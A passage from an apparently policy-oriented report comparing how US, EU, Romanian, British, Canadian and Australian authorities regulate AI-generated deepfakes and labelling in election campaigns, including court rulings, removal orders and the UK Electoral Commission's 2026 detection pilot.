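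The Senate Rules Committee did not advance the nominees until 1 December, in a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December, five weeks after the midterms. With both nominees seated, the commission would have two Democrats and two Republicans, and every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous. Issue One welcomed the prospect of the commission resuming its work in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but the commission's rule on AI would be as unclear as before.

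### The other federal regulator

In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring radio and television stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content and to note this in their public advertising files. Because the rule would have applied to broadcasters, it would have covered ads from outside groups as well as candidates, but not ads on social media.

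Cooksey had written to the agency's chair that June to say the plan would intrude on his commission's authority and could confuse people before the election. Weintraub wrote three days later in support of the plan, arguing that the agency could contribute its expertise in telecommunications. The proposal then stalled. In September 2026 there was still no federal requirement to label AI in political ads.

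### The states act instead

States have filled much of the gap, mostly through their legislatures. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 states with election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, plus California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had permanently blocked. That fits the law firm Wiley's count from June.

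Some states, though fewer than have labelling laws, ban certain deepfakes outright. Maryland's ban applies all year, while those in Minnesota and Texas apply only for a set period before an election. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, Montana and Virginia instead give people rights over their own image and voice, so a candidate can sue over an unauthorised imitation. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can ask a court to order its removal.

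Public enforcement falls to several kinds of body.

| State | What the law does | Who acts on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Requires disclosure of AI in political ads | The Secretary of State |
| Michigan | Requires disclosure of AI or "materially deceptive media" in campaign ads | The attorney general, among others |
| Maryland | Bans deceptive deepfakes | The state only |
| Florida | Requires a disclaimer | The Florida Elections Commission, which takes complaints from anyone |
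| California | Requires political committees to label AI ads | The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator |

Florida and California come closest to South Korea's arrangement, in which parliament wrote the rule and a commission enforces it. In other states, the enforcer is often an elected politician with a party affiliation, which raises a question of fairness. Paxton, for example, was attorney general of Texas while his Senate campaign ran AI ads, though he was not necessarily responsible for enforcing the state's deepfake law.

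Jonathan Lockwood gave Oregon's law an early test by posting a flurry of AI videos while running in the May 2026 Republican primary for a seat in Congress. OPB (2026) reported that the Secretary of State's office was still investigating in July, after Lockwood had lost. A penalty might discourage future candidates, but it could not change what voters saw before the primary.

Lockwood's case also raises the question of whether state AI rules can apply to federal races. Federal campaign law overrides state law on the election of federal officials, so a candidate for Congress could argue that they cannot. A state would probably answer that it is regulating deception, not campaign finance. If courts accepted the candidate's argument, no federal or state AI rule would cover ads in House and Senate races.

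Texas's ban covers only the 30 days before an election, so it did not apply to the Citizens for Sanity ads that appeared in June.

### What the courts have struck down

The First Amendment has been a serious obstacle to bans. California passed AB 2839 in September 2024 as an emergency measure against deceptive election content, and a federal judge soon blocked most of it. According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, the judge found that the law was probably too broad and restricted protected political speech, including satire.

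The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes an exception in the law for parody and satire, while Wiley attributes the rulings against California and Hawaii to missing exemptions. Both can be right about California, because AB 2839 exempted satire only if the maker labelled it. The judge treated the label as a burden on speech too, because a joke loses much of its point when it must carry a label in large type.

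A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block political deepfakes. Elon Musk's company X challenged it, and a judge struck it down because federal law already protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling leaves American states without binding removal orders, the tool that India's government and Brazil's electoral court rely on most.

Minnesota's ban looks at least as vulnerable as California's. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, it forbids unauthorised deepfakes of candidates made to injure them or influence the election, even if they are labelled. R Street considers the Minnesota and Texas bans legally shaky after the California ruling. Minnesota's was still in force in August 2026.

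One reason is the plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad and challenged the laws of both states. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to block Minnesota's law during the case, partly because no reasonable viewer would take Kohls's parodies as real, so the ban did not threaten him. The decision left open whether the ban is constitutional. X separately sued Minnesota that April.

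Labelling laws are easier to defend in court because they let the ad run. These rulings did not cover California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". The ruling on AB 2839 suggests that courts may still object to a labelling law if it covers satire or requires a notice so large that it spoils the ad.

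### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has also put pressure on state AI laws in general. Under a December 2025 executive order, states with AI laws that officials identify as onerous could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies must consider making other grants depend on states not enforcing such laws. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Enacts First-of-Its-Kind AI Disclosure Law* adds that the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Because that standard would concern AI models, it may not affect laws about campaign ads. The 29 state laws were still in effect eight months after the order.

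Congress could replace the patchwork with a single rule but has not. Kuckuk (2025) reports in *The Federal and State Legislative Landscape on the Use of AI* that one bill, the Securing Elections From AI Deception Act, would have required both campaigns and third-party groups to disclose their use of AI. That would have closed the largest gap in the existing statute, a gap that the Federal Election Commission cannot close by interpretation.

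### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project published three counts of AI ads before the $187 million total for the midterms came out, and recorded whether each ad disclosed its use of AI.

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Ads without an AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

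Disclosure seems to have become rarer as AI ads became common, but some of the change probably comes from the method. The researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which favours labelled ads. In May their staff had only just begun checking other ads by eye, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and further checking would have added mainly unlabelled ads. The true share without a label is probably above 70% even now, since an unlabelled AI street scene is easy to miss.

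Sponsors also spent more per ad on ads without a disclosure label. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published in September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending. That works out at roughly $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $350,000 for each labelled one. This does not show that leaving off the label helped sponsors, because well-funded sponsors may have been less inclined to use one.

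The 70% figure also does not measure lawbreaking, because many state laws apply only to deceptive content or only near an election, and about 20 states had no law in effect. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame these uneven state laws for the missing disclosures. The laws may well be part of the cause, but the published totals do not separate ads in states that require labels from ads elsewhere, and no one seems to have published that comparison. The closest evidence comes from Gueorguieva and colleagues, who found that candidates under state AI laws did not use measurably less AI, but that finding concerns AI use rather than labelling.

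Deseret News (2026) described three AI ads from the Texas Senate race that suggest how much disclosure is left to the sponsor. Paxton's ad showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The scene was obviously fabricated and the least believable of the three, but the ad was the only one with a disclosure, which was in small print. Cornyn's reply, which showed Paxton driving with his alleged mistresses, had none, and neither did the Republican Senate committee's ad with a fake Talarico.

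Researchers could make the missing comparison with data that mostly exists. The Wesleyan team has already coded its ads for disclaimers, so researchers would need to add the state where each ad ran and whether that state's law applied on the day. If the 220 ads split evenly between states that did and did not require labels, the sample could reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points in disclosure rates. Detecting a smaller gap would require the full set of ads from the campaign's last three weeks, which fell within the pre-election period covered by many state laws.

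## Who polices campaign AI in the European Union?

Several bodies share the job of policing campaign AI in the European Union. EU legislators write the binding law, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and national authorities run the elections and deal with the parties. The Commission is the EU's executive, not an election commission. Since August 2026 EU law has required campaigns to disclose deepfakes, but national AI regulators will do most of the enforcement, and most of them play no part in running elections.

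### Who does what

| Law | Who has to comply | What it requires on campaign AI | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 35 | The largest platforms and search engines | Reduce risks to elections; guidelines recommend AI labels | The European Commission |
| Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | Sponsors of political ads and those who publish them | Disclose AI used to target or deliver an ad, but not AI used to make it | National authorities, including data protection regulators |
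| AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies and professional users of AI, including parties | Mark AI output and disclose deepfakes | Mostly national AI regulators |
| National election law | Parties and candidates | Varies by country | Election commissions and courts |

The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. When Romanians complained about TikTok in 2024, the country's communications regulator, ANCOM, said the European Commission was responsible for directly supervising such a platform, according to Radio Moldova. ANCOM coordinates the Act in Romania but has no mandate to decide which posts are illegal.

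An election commission can still act through Article 9 of the Act, which covers orders from national authorities to remove illegal content. Article 9 specifies what such an order must contain and requires the platform to report what it did in response. The power to order a removal must come from national law, so it varies by country.

### The Commission's guidelines for platforms

On 26 March 2024, about ten weeks before the European Parliament elections, the Commission published guidelines on how the largest platforms should protect elections. *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that a public consultation had drawn 77 replies.

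The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend that platforms clearly label synthetic images that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as genuine. Companies whose own tools can produce deceptive material should make that material detectable. The guidelines also recommend a dedicated team for each election, with staff who know the country and its language. Protective measures should be working at least one to six months before the electoral period, depending on the risk, and continue for at least a month after the vote.

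The guidelines are not binding, but they rest on a binding duty. Article 35 of the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. A platform that follows the guidelines can point to them if the Commission asks how it met that duty. A platform that ignores them has to show that its own measures work as well, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if they do not. The guidelines therefore have more force than India's advisories, which carry no comparable penalty.

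The weakness of EU oversight is timing. In December 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of Romania's presidential election, after the country's Constitutional Court had annulled the vote, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024). The investigation's conclusions were "still awaited" four days after the repeat election ended, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025). According to the same comment, TikTok introduced its Electoral Centre for the repeat election only ten days before the vote. The guidelines had recommended at least a month.

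### The political advertising regulation

Regulation 2024/900, which took full effect in October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label that names the sponsor and states whether the sponsor targeted the ad at particular groups. The sponsor must disclose if AI chose who saw an ad, but not if AI made the picture in it. The regulation was written mainly to address hidden money and the misuse of personal data, so an ad with an accurate sponsor label can still contain a deepfake.

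The regulation matters for campaign AI mainly because of its definition of a "political actor". The definition covers parties, candidates, elected officials and campaign organisations, as well as anyone who represents or acts on behalf of one of them and promotes its political objectives. That last category is meant to cover hired influencers, who fall into a gap in the Philippine rules. Officials must also judge whether a person who praises a candidate online is acting for the campaign or just expressing an opinion. Romania adopted the definition early, and its electoral bureau got into trouble over this question.

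### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI tools to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. This disclosure rule covers parties but not voters who make a fake for fun.

In 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy. The package postponed many of the Act's other duties but not the disclosure of deepfakes, which Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms took effect on 2 August. AI tools already on the market by that date had until 2 December to start marking their output, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says this grace period does not cover deepfake disclosure.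 Both the marking and disclosure duties now apply. The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, and the accompanying code on marking AI content is voluntary, according to COBALT, a law firm.

Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. That is far more than the 30,000 reais a Brazilian judge can impose for a deepfake. But Article 50 provides no quick way to get an unlabelled video taken down before a vote, and a regulator that opens a case in the last week of a campaign will finish it long after the vote.

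Its scope is also fairly narrow. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. This leaves out cartoons, as does the test Brazil's electoral court adopted in September 2026. A realistic video of a rival taking a bribe clearly meets the definition. A photorealistic crowd of invented migrants is a harder case, because they resemble nobody in particular. Evident satire needs only a discreet notice. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, which will exempt most campaign speeches and press releases.

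### Romania's order to TikTok in 2024

Romania's Central Electoral Bureau is formed for each election from judges, electoral officials and party representatives. On 20 November 2024, four days before the first round of the presidential election, it ordered the removal of online propaganda for Călin Georgescu that lacked a code identifying the campaign's financial agent. Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had polled below 1% at the start of the month.

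According to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the order reached TikTok at 8 a.m. on 21 November. TikTok confirmed at 1:47 p.m. the next day, almost 30 hours later, that it had blocked the posts for viewers in Romania. The note adds that later checks found the content still available there on election day. According to ITmania, TikTok says that it acted within 24 hours and that posts on other platforms also lacked the code. Both accounts of the timing can be right if TikTok blocked the posts some hours before it confirmed this. The disagreement over what voters could still see may be due to copies of the posts, which the order's list would not have covered.

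Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court then annulled the election, citing coordinated manipulation on social networks and violations of campaign finance law. The intelligence note describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts, paid influencers and instructions sent through Telegram, but it does not mention AI. The case is relevant here because Romania's next step concerned removal orders, which would work the same way against a deepfake.

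### Same-day rulings and a five-hour deadline

For the repeat election in May 2025, Romania's government rewrote the procedure without waiting for parliament. Its *Emergency Ordinance no. 1/2025* (2025) let anyone complain to the bureau about campaign material on a large platform and required the bureau to rule the same day. If the bureau upheld the complaint, its decision counted as an Article 9 order. The Permanent Electoral Authority, which organises Romanian elections, passed the order to the platform, which had five hours to remove the material or face a fine of 1% to 5% of its turnover. Anyone who objected had 48 hours to go to the Bucharest Court of Appeal.

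The platform's short five-hour deadline starts only after the bureau rules. If the bureau took 12 hours to rule on a complaint and the platform used its full five, removal after 17 hours would prevent about 2% of the views of a Facebook post with a three-hour half-life (the time it takes to get half its views), and about 61% for content with a 24-hour half-life.

Complaints soon overwhelmed the bureau. ODIHR's *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the report of international observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), counted more than 6,000 decisions on online content and more than 10,500 requests to platforms for removal. The bureau published 3,022 of the decisions in the last four days of the run-off campaign, about 755 a day. ODIHR found errors in some of the decisions and inconsistent assessments of similar complaints.

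Most of the decisions concerned TikTok, which removed many of the posts quickly. Platforms seem to have complied less often with requests that weren't backed by an order. The interior ministry, ANCOM and the broadcasting council flagged about 6,500 posts and accounts, and by the day of the run-off TikTok had removed roughly 27% of what authorities flagged to it and Meta 60%. The comparison between orders and requests is crude, because many of the flags concerned fake accounts, which are harder to judge than a missing label.

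Meta disagreed with some of the bureau's decisions and refused to restrict some of the posts. It is unclear whether Romania tried to fine the company for this. According to CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, ten Romanian civic groups had argued that the country could not, because the Digital Services Act leaves regulating the largest platforms to the Commission. Their objection seems stronger against a fine based on turnover than against the removal orders, which Article 9 of the Act allows.

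### Who counted as a political actor

The ordinance required political actors to put sponsor details on their campaign material, and the bureau treated some private citizens as political actors. Early in the campaign it issued 166 decisions in ten days, some against people with no party role, including the former judge Cristi Danileț and the university professor Adrian Papahagi. G4Media's *Critical moment for democracy in Romania*, an opinion article, called this the return of censorship. It argued that the bureau never showed that these people represented a campaign, but assumed it from their political opinions. Eight organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter on 7 April.

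ODIHR reached much the same view, finding that the bureau had applied the definition inconsistently and at times too broadly. People with no public link to a party told the observers that the bureau had ordered their posts removed, and many others kept their opinions to themselves to avoid a fine. Fines for political actors ran from 15,000 to 50,000 lei (about €3,000 to €10,000).

The courts corrected little of this in time. The Bucharest Court of Appeal ruled on 89 complaints, mostly about online content, and rejected them all, sometimes giving the parties 30 to 60 minutes to respond. Plaintiffs asked it 15 times to refer the meaning of "political actor" to the EU's Court of Justice, and it refused each time. Of the 33 cases that went on to Romania's High Court, three succeeded at least in part, including one that Meta brought. The low rate of reversal is weak evidence of how many orders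 were sound, because plaintiffs challenged only about 1.5% of the bureau's decisions in court.

APADOR-CH's *The Government introduces the political control of online communication* raised a more basic objection before the campaign. The Romanian rights group pointed out that the orders took effect before any court reviewed them, and that the bureaus issuing them were political bodies. Party representatives sat on the bureaus, and ODIHR noted that the seats went first to parties already in parliament, regardless of which candidates were running. A rival's party could therefore help decide whether a post by an independent candidate's supporter stayed up. Brazil's electoral court also orders removals quickly, but its members are judges and lawyers.

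The ordinance also barely addressed AI, and none of the notices it required concerned AI. ODIHR observed AI-generated content in the campaign, often spread by influencers, along with unlabelled AI images that the platforms' own terms prohibit. A party could have posted a deepfake with the correct sponsor details and met all the ordinance's labelling rules, while the bureau was taking down genuine opinions from people who had omitted those details.

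### The code that parties signed

Voluntary commitments covered AI more directly. On 9 April 2024, Europe-wide parties signed a code of conduct for that June's European Parliament elections. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, had drafted it with them and the Commission. The *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024) bans deceptive fakes of candidates and officials, whether or not AI made them, and permits AI-generated content only when the party clearly labels it. This labelling rule is broader than Article 50 is now, since it includes cartoons and stock scenes.

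Ten Europe-wide parties signed the code, but only seven national parties did, and national parties run most of the campaigning. The code has no penalties and no body to hear complaints. Signatories agreed to encourage their member parties to follow it, to welcome outside observers and to hold a review afterwards.

Identity and Democracy, a far-right alliance, did not sign the code on the first day, but Euronews (2024) reported that it said it wanted to join, and it is on the final list. It is also the only signatory known to have broken the code. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) found that the alliance had used AI imagery in its campaign despite signing. Two of its members, France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega, also used AI, but neither party had signed separately.

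The most thorough audit covers France. In *Artificial Elections*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and official social media accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions from 1 May to 28 June 2024. They looked for AI images by eye, tested the suspected ones with two detection tools and a reverse image search, and kept only those on which all the methods agreed. They found 51 posts containing 25 different AI images, none of which the parties or platforms had labelled.

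The count of zero labelled images is probably reliable, because labelled images would have been the easiest to find. The platforms had less excuse than the parties, since Google, Meta and TikTok had all promised in an industry accord that February to detect and respond to deceptive AI content about elections.

The study is weaker evidence that parties broke their promises. Romano and colleagues write that the images conflicted with the code, but none of the French parties they found using them had signed it. Part of their sample also comes from the campaign for France's snap parliamentary election, which the code did not cover. The audit does show how little a code achieves when the parties most likely to break it can stay out. Three far-right parties accounted for 49 of the 51 posts, with 33 from Reconquête, nine from Les Patriotes and seven from Rassemblement National. The figure for Rassemblement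 National is too low, because much of its AI imagery ran on separate accounts for a campaign called "L'Europe Sans Eux" ("Europe without them").

Claes de Vreese, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested to the European Digital Media Observatory that AI appeals to far-right parties because it quickly produces striking images that suit their messages. As in the United States, an evenly applied labelling rule would at first mainly affect one side.

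France's data protection authority, CNIL, noticed the growing use of AI and wrote to party leaders, asking them to respect voters' personal data. The letter was an advisory much like India's, but CNIL has no role in running elections.

### France in 2026, and the ads that disappeared

AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise for France's municipal elections, covering 14 January to 14 March 2026. Parties were using AI more routinely, often for work that people used to do, and in cartoon styles as well as realistic ones. Most of the AI content still had no label, even when it contained an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID. Platforms could have caught the watermarked content most easily, because software can read a watermark without anyone having to judge how the picture looks.

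"Most" is an improvement on "all", but the two samples are not quite comparable because the second covered only parties running in the municipal elections. Use was still heaviest on the right, with Reconquête again prominent, but President Macron's party, Renaissance, was now prominent too, although the 2024 audit had found no AI images from it.

Both audits covered what parties posted on their own accounts. Paid advertising has become much harder to study, because Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU by October 2025 rather than comply with the new advertising regulation. Both companies cited legal uncertainty. Until then, their public archives had recorded who paid for each political ad and roughly how much.

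Romania's 2025 election shows how useful those records were. Using Meta's archive, ODIHR put the candidates' spending on Meta ads at about 10 million lei (€2 million). Only one first-round candidate listed Meta costs separately in reports to the electoral authority, for 656,000 lei. The Wesleyan researchers could put a dollar figure on AI ads in the American midterms, but nobody could do the same for AI ads on Meta or Google in the 2026 French campaign.

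Paid persuasion continued after the withdrawal. The Digital Services Act still requires the largest platforms to keep an archive of all their ads, so a political ad that slips through remains on record. Without the political tag, though, a researcher has to know which advertiser to look for. Payments to influencers leave no such record. According to the intelligence note, a South African firm offered influencers €1,000 to share a single video during Romania's 2024 campaign. A regulation meant to make political money more visible may have pushed some of it towards such payments, though nobody appears to have measured how much.

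There also appears to be no audit of campaigns since Article 50 took effect, although Sweden and Latvia have both held general elections since August 2026. France will elect a president in April 2027, and researchers can compare that campaign with the findings of the two AI Forensics studies.

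## What can a commission do without the power to make rules?

A commission that cannot make rules can still look for fakes, warn the candidates they target, correct false statements about the vote and ask platforms to remove posts. Britain's Electoral Commission built a system to do all of this for the May 2026 elections. It found few serious fakes, and it could not have forced anyone to take them down.

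### What the British commission can enforce

The commission mainly enforces the law on parties' donations and spending. It also enforces rules on digital imprints, the notices on online campaign material that name the publisher and the person or party behind it. The imprint rules are the nearest thing it has to a binding rule on campaign AI, but a deepfake with an accurate imprint complies with them. No British law requires parties to label AI content, according to *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes*, a briefing by the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

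The commission has no power to regulate whether campaign claims are true. Ball reported that its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, says it should not referee disputes between candidates. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it a crime to publish false statements about a candidate's character or conduct to affect an election, but the police and prosecutors enforce it. Parliament wrote that section in the age of printed leaflets, and Full Fact says it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a false statement.

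Other laws offer little more. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, a rival party. Freeman went to the police, who said the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. The Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexualised deepfakes of politicians (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). A politician can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and the account that posted the video may be anonymous.

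### How the alert system works

The pilot ran from April to June 2026 and covered England, Scotland and Wales, which voted on 7 May. The commission developed it with an innovation unit in the Home Office that evaluates detection tools, and hired private companies to run the software around the clock. AI scanned posts and flagged suspected deepfakes, and a human analyst reviewed each one before the commission acted. Staff then aimed to tell the candidate or party concerned within three hours of the post going up. Rangarajan chose that target because he thinks a post takes about three hours to go viral.

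A candidate who gets an alert can deny the fake publicly, report it to the platform or go to the police. The commission can also publish a correction, refer the post to the police or ask the platform to remove it. The Electoral Commission announced that the system would look for fake videos of candidates withdrawing and fake audio of them making offensive remarks. The audio is harder to judge, because a commission knows who is on the ballot but has to rely largely on the candidate's word about what was said in a private conversation.

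The system does not depend on finding out who made a fake. Rangarajan told a House of Commons committee, a week after the pilot began, that tracing and prosecuting a deepfake's maker takes months or years, by which time the election is over. He called the commission's approach "provenance-agnostic". This is sensible, because even specialists sometimes cannot establish how someone made a fake. In evidence to the same committee, Full Fact described an audio clip from the 2024 campaign in which Keir Starmer, then the Labour leader, supposedly said he hated Liverpool. One post of it had more than 400,000 views. Full Fact found no evidence that the clip was real, but could not tell whether it came from AI, clever editing or a skilled impersonator. The commission could have acted on such a clip without settling that question, although AI-detection software might not have flagged an impersonator.

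### What the pilot found

Rangarajan told a panel in October that the software had analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of those seriously misleading and referred them to platforms or the police. He said none had a large effect.

The workload was only two or three flags a day, which suggests the commission set a high threshold. The image detector that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about one real image in ten. If only a tenth of the three million posts had contained images, that detector would have raised about 30,000 false alarms. A high threshold reduces the staff's work but misses more fakes. The pilot's totals don't show how many fakes it missed, how many flags came within three hours, or how many of the ten posts the platforms removed.

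Voters reported seeing far more AI content than the pilot found. In a poll published by the think tank Demos, 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated material about a candidate or politician before the May elections (Lepper, 2026, *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*). The poll questioned 2,005 British adults online between 30 April and 6 May, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*.

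The two results are compatible. A single post can reach many thousands of people, and the poll also counted harmless AI images, which were outside the pilot's scope. People can also misjudge what they have seen. In 2024 social media users suspected that Mark Matlock, a real Reform UK candidate, did not exist because he "looked AI-generated" on his leaflets. The poll is therefore better evidence that voters are suspicious than that deepfakes are common, and the pilot is weak evidence of how much AI the campaigns used.

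### What an alert can achieve

Alerting a candidate to a fake does not by itself prevent anyone from seeing it. If the alert takes three hours to reach the candidate, about half the audience of a typical Facebook post has already seen the fake. If the platform removes the post an hour later, it prevents about 40% of the views.

Platforms rarely respond that fast to a request alone. Meta cooperated with the Philippine commission but was slow, granting most of its requests within a day. TikTok left up most of what the Romanian authorities flagged.

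Correction can make up for some of this, because a candidate can deny a fake without anyone's permission. A fast correction can also prevent more reposts than a slow removal. According to published estimates for X's community notes, a note displayed four hours after posting would prevent about 38% of reposts, compared with 24% for a takedown after 12 hours.

The comparison makes the commission look more effective than it is, however, because the commission depends on X's users to add the note, and that process can go wrong. Full Fact cites an investigation by the publication Indicator, which found that five users worked together during the 2024 general election to remove notes from accounts linked to the Conservative party. A correction on the commission's own website or account may never reach the people who saw the fake.

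A commission's public correction would be most useful in small contests that journalists ignore. Catherine Connolly's denial that she had withdrawn was national news in Ireland within a day, but a candidate for a district council may have a few hundred followers and no press officer. The commission's statement may then be the only correction that voters hear. If few people have seen a fake, a private warning is probably better, since a public correction could bring it more attention.

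### Asking the parties

In May 2024, two months before a general election, charities and public figures asked the parties to agree on guidelines for using AI in campaigns. The signatories included the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and the Electoral Reform Society's chief executive. The parties don't seem to have reached a common agreement. Only four parties signed a separate Full Fact pledge on honest campaigning that year, and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats were not among them.

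By April 2026 the parties had their own codes of conduct and had shared them with the commission. The commission condensed the codes into one set of principles, including a promise not to use material designed to mislead voters, and planned to send the principles to independent candidates too. This was a modest success for a regulator with no power to write rules. It got something like a common standard by collecting what parties had already promised, which made it hard for any party to object.

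But a party that breaks the principles faces no penalty, and the principles still allow many uses of AI. Rangarajan told the MPs that one party had used a slightly AI-generated image that morning, and that there appeared to be an AI-generated candidate in Scotland. Shortly before the election, Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) concluded that campaigns were using AI imagery in increasingly complicated ways.

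### Asking Parliament

The British commission has asked for more power but has been unsure what form it should take. In January 2026 it was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers from the government, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Sarah Mackie, who heads the commission in Scotland, wanted to be able to "demand something is taken down", as quoted in Briefly's *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*. Three months later an MP asked Rangarajan whether the government had missed an opportunity in its Representation of the People Bill, a large package of electoral reforms. He said the commission had not been able to come up with a provision to add, and might have more to suggest after the pilot.

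Mackie's request would be hard to draft into law because a removal order needs a legal test for what a platform must remove, and British law has no clear offence that covers a non-sexual deepfake of a politician. Parliament would have to define the forbidden content first, as Brazil's electoral court tried to do, and then decide whether a commission that avoids judging campaign claims should apply the definition.

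The table shows how the main proposals had fared by 1 December 2026.

| Proposed change | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power to order platforms to remove posts | The commission | Not granted |
| Update section 106 to cover manipulated audio and video | The commission and a parliamentary inquiry into the security of MPs and candidates | Missing from the bill when MPs first debated it |
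| AI labels on platforms | The commission, for election periods, and Full Fact | Full Fact's amendment ruled outside the bill's scope |
| Ban on deepfakes of politicians | Several members of the House of Lords | Rejected by ministers on 30 November |

Ministers rejected the ban because they saw no "reliable" way to tell whether content is real. That is a good argument against relying on detection software, but not against every rule. A candidate knows whether she has withdrawn, so nobody needs software to identify a fake withdrawal announcement. A recording of a candidate taking a bribe is harder to judge, because a guilty candidate would also call it fake. The ministers' objection is weakest against a labelling duty for parties, which know whether they used AI. Full Fact proposed such a duty, with civil penalties, for campaign material that manipulates a political figure's voice or image.

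Some proposals would have given the commission more access to information. In March 2026 a witness from Demos told MPs that regulators had a "real evidence gap" and supported an amendment by the MP Emily Darlington to let the commission investigate platforms' internal data (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Full Fact's *Increase the investigative powers of the Electoral Commission* argued that the bill's stronger enforcement powers would have less practical effect unless the commission could also obtain information outside a formal investigation.

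Without access to a platform's data, a commission can use a scanner to find a post but cannot tell how the platform's algorithm distributed it. Rangarajan said in October that the commission thought it had detected signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one British election, meaning that a platform had promoted one side's posts and suppressed the other's. He said British law offered no solution. Brazil's electoral court had similar trouble with Meta, even though the court could issue orders and fines.

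UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would extend Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services. It does not mention AI, but it would keep paid political ads made with AI off YouTube, though parties could still post the same videos on their own accounts. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House of Lords and the amendment was awaiting a decision.

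Any new rule will also take time to apply. By convention, changes to British electoral law should be in place six months before a vote, so a provision added in December 2026 would come too late for the local elections of May 2027. Until a new rule applies, the commission has only its alerts, and those may not continue. It paid for the pilot from its existing budget, and Rangarajan told MPs that it would drop the system if it did not work. In October he said other bodies might be better placed to monitor social media, provided the commission could use the results.

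### Canada and Australia

Election officials in Canada and Australia also told their parliaments that they lacked the tools to deal with campaign AI, and neither country changed its law before its 2025 election. In late 2024 Canada's chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, recommended labels on AI-generated campaign material and a wider ban on impersonating candidates. A government bill to update the election law died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, and the country voted that April.

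Tom Rogers, then Australia's electoral commissioner, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that his agency had neither the legal tools nor the technical capability to deal with false AI content about an election. The government introduced a bill against misleading political advertising that November, but it lapsed before the May 2025 election.

Australia's commission has relied on public correction instead. It publishes a register of prominent false claims about how elections are run, with the facts beside each one. Like its British counterpart, it stays out of arguments between candidates, which protects its reputation for neutrality. The register works for claims with a clear official answer, such as whether a vote is going ahead, but voters have to look it up. It also doesn't help a candidate whose voice is cloned to say something offensive.

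## What changes when parliament writes the rule and the commission enforces it?

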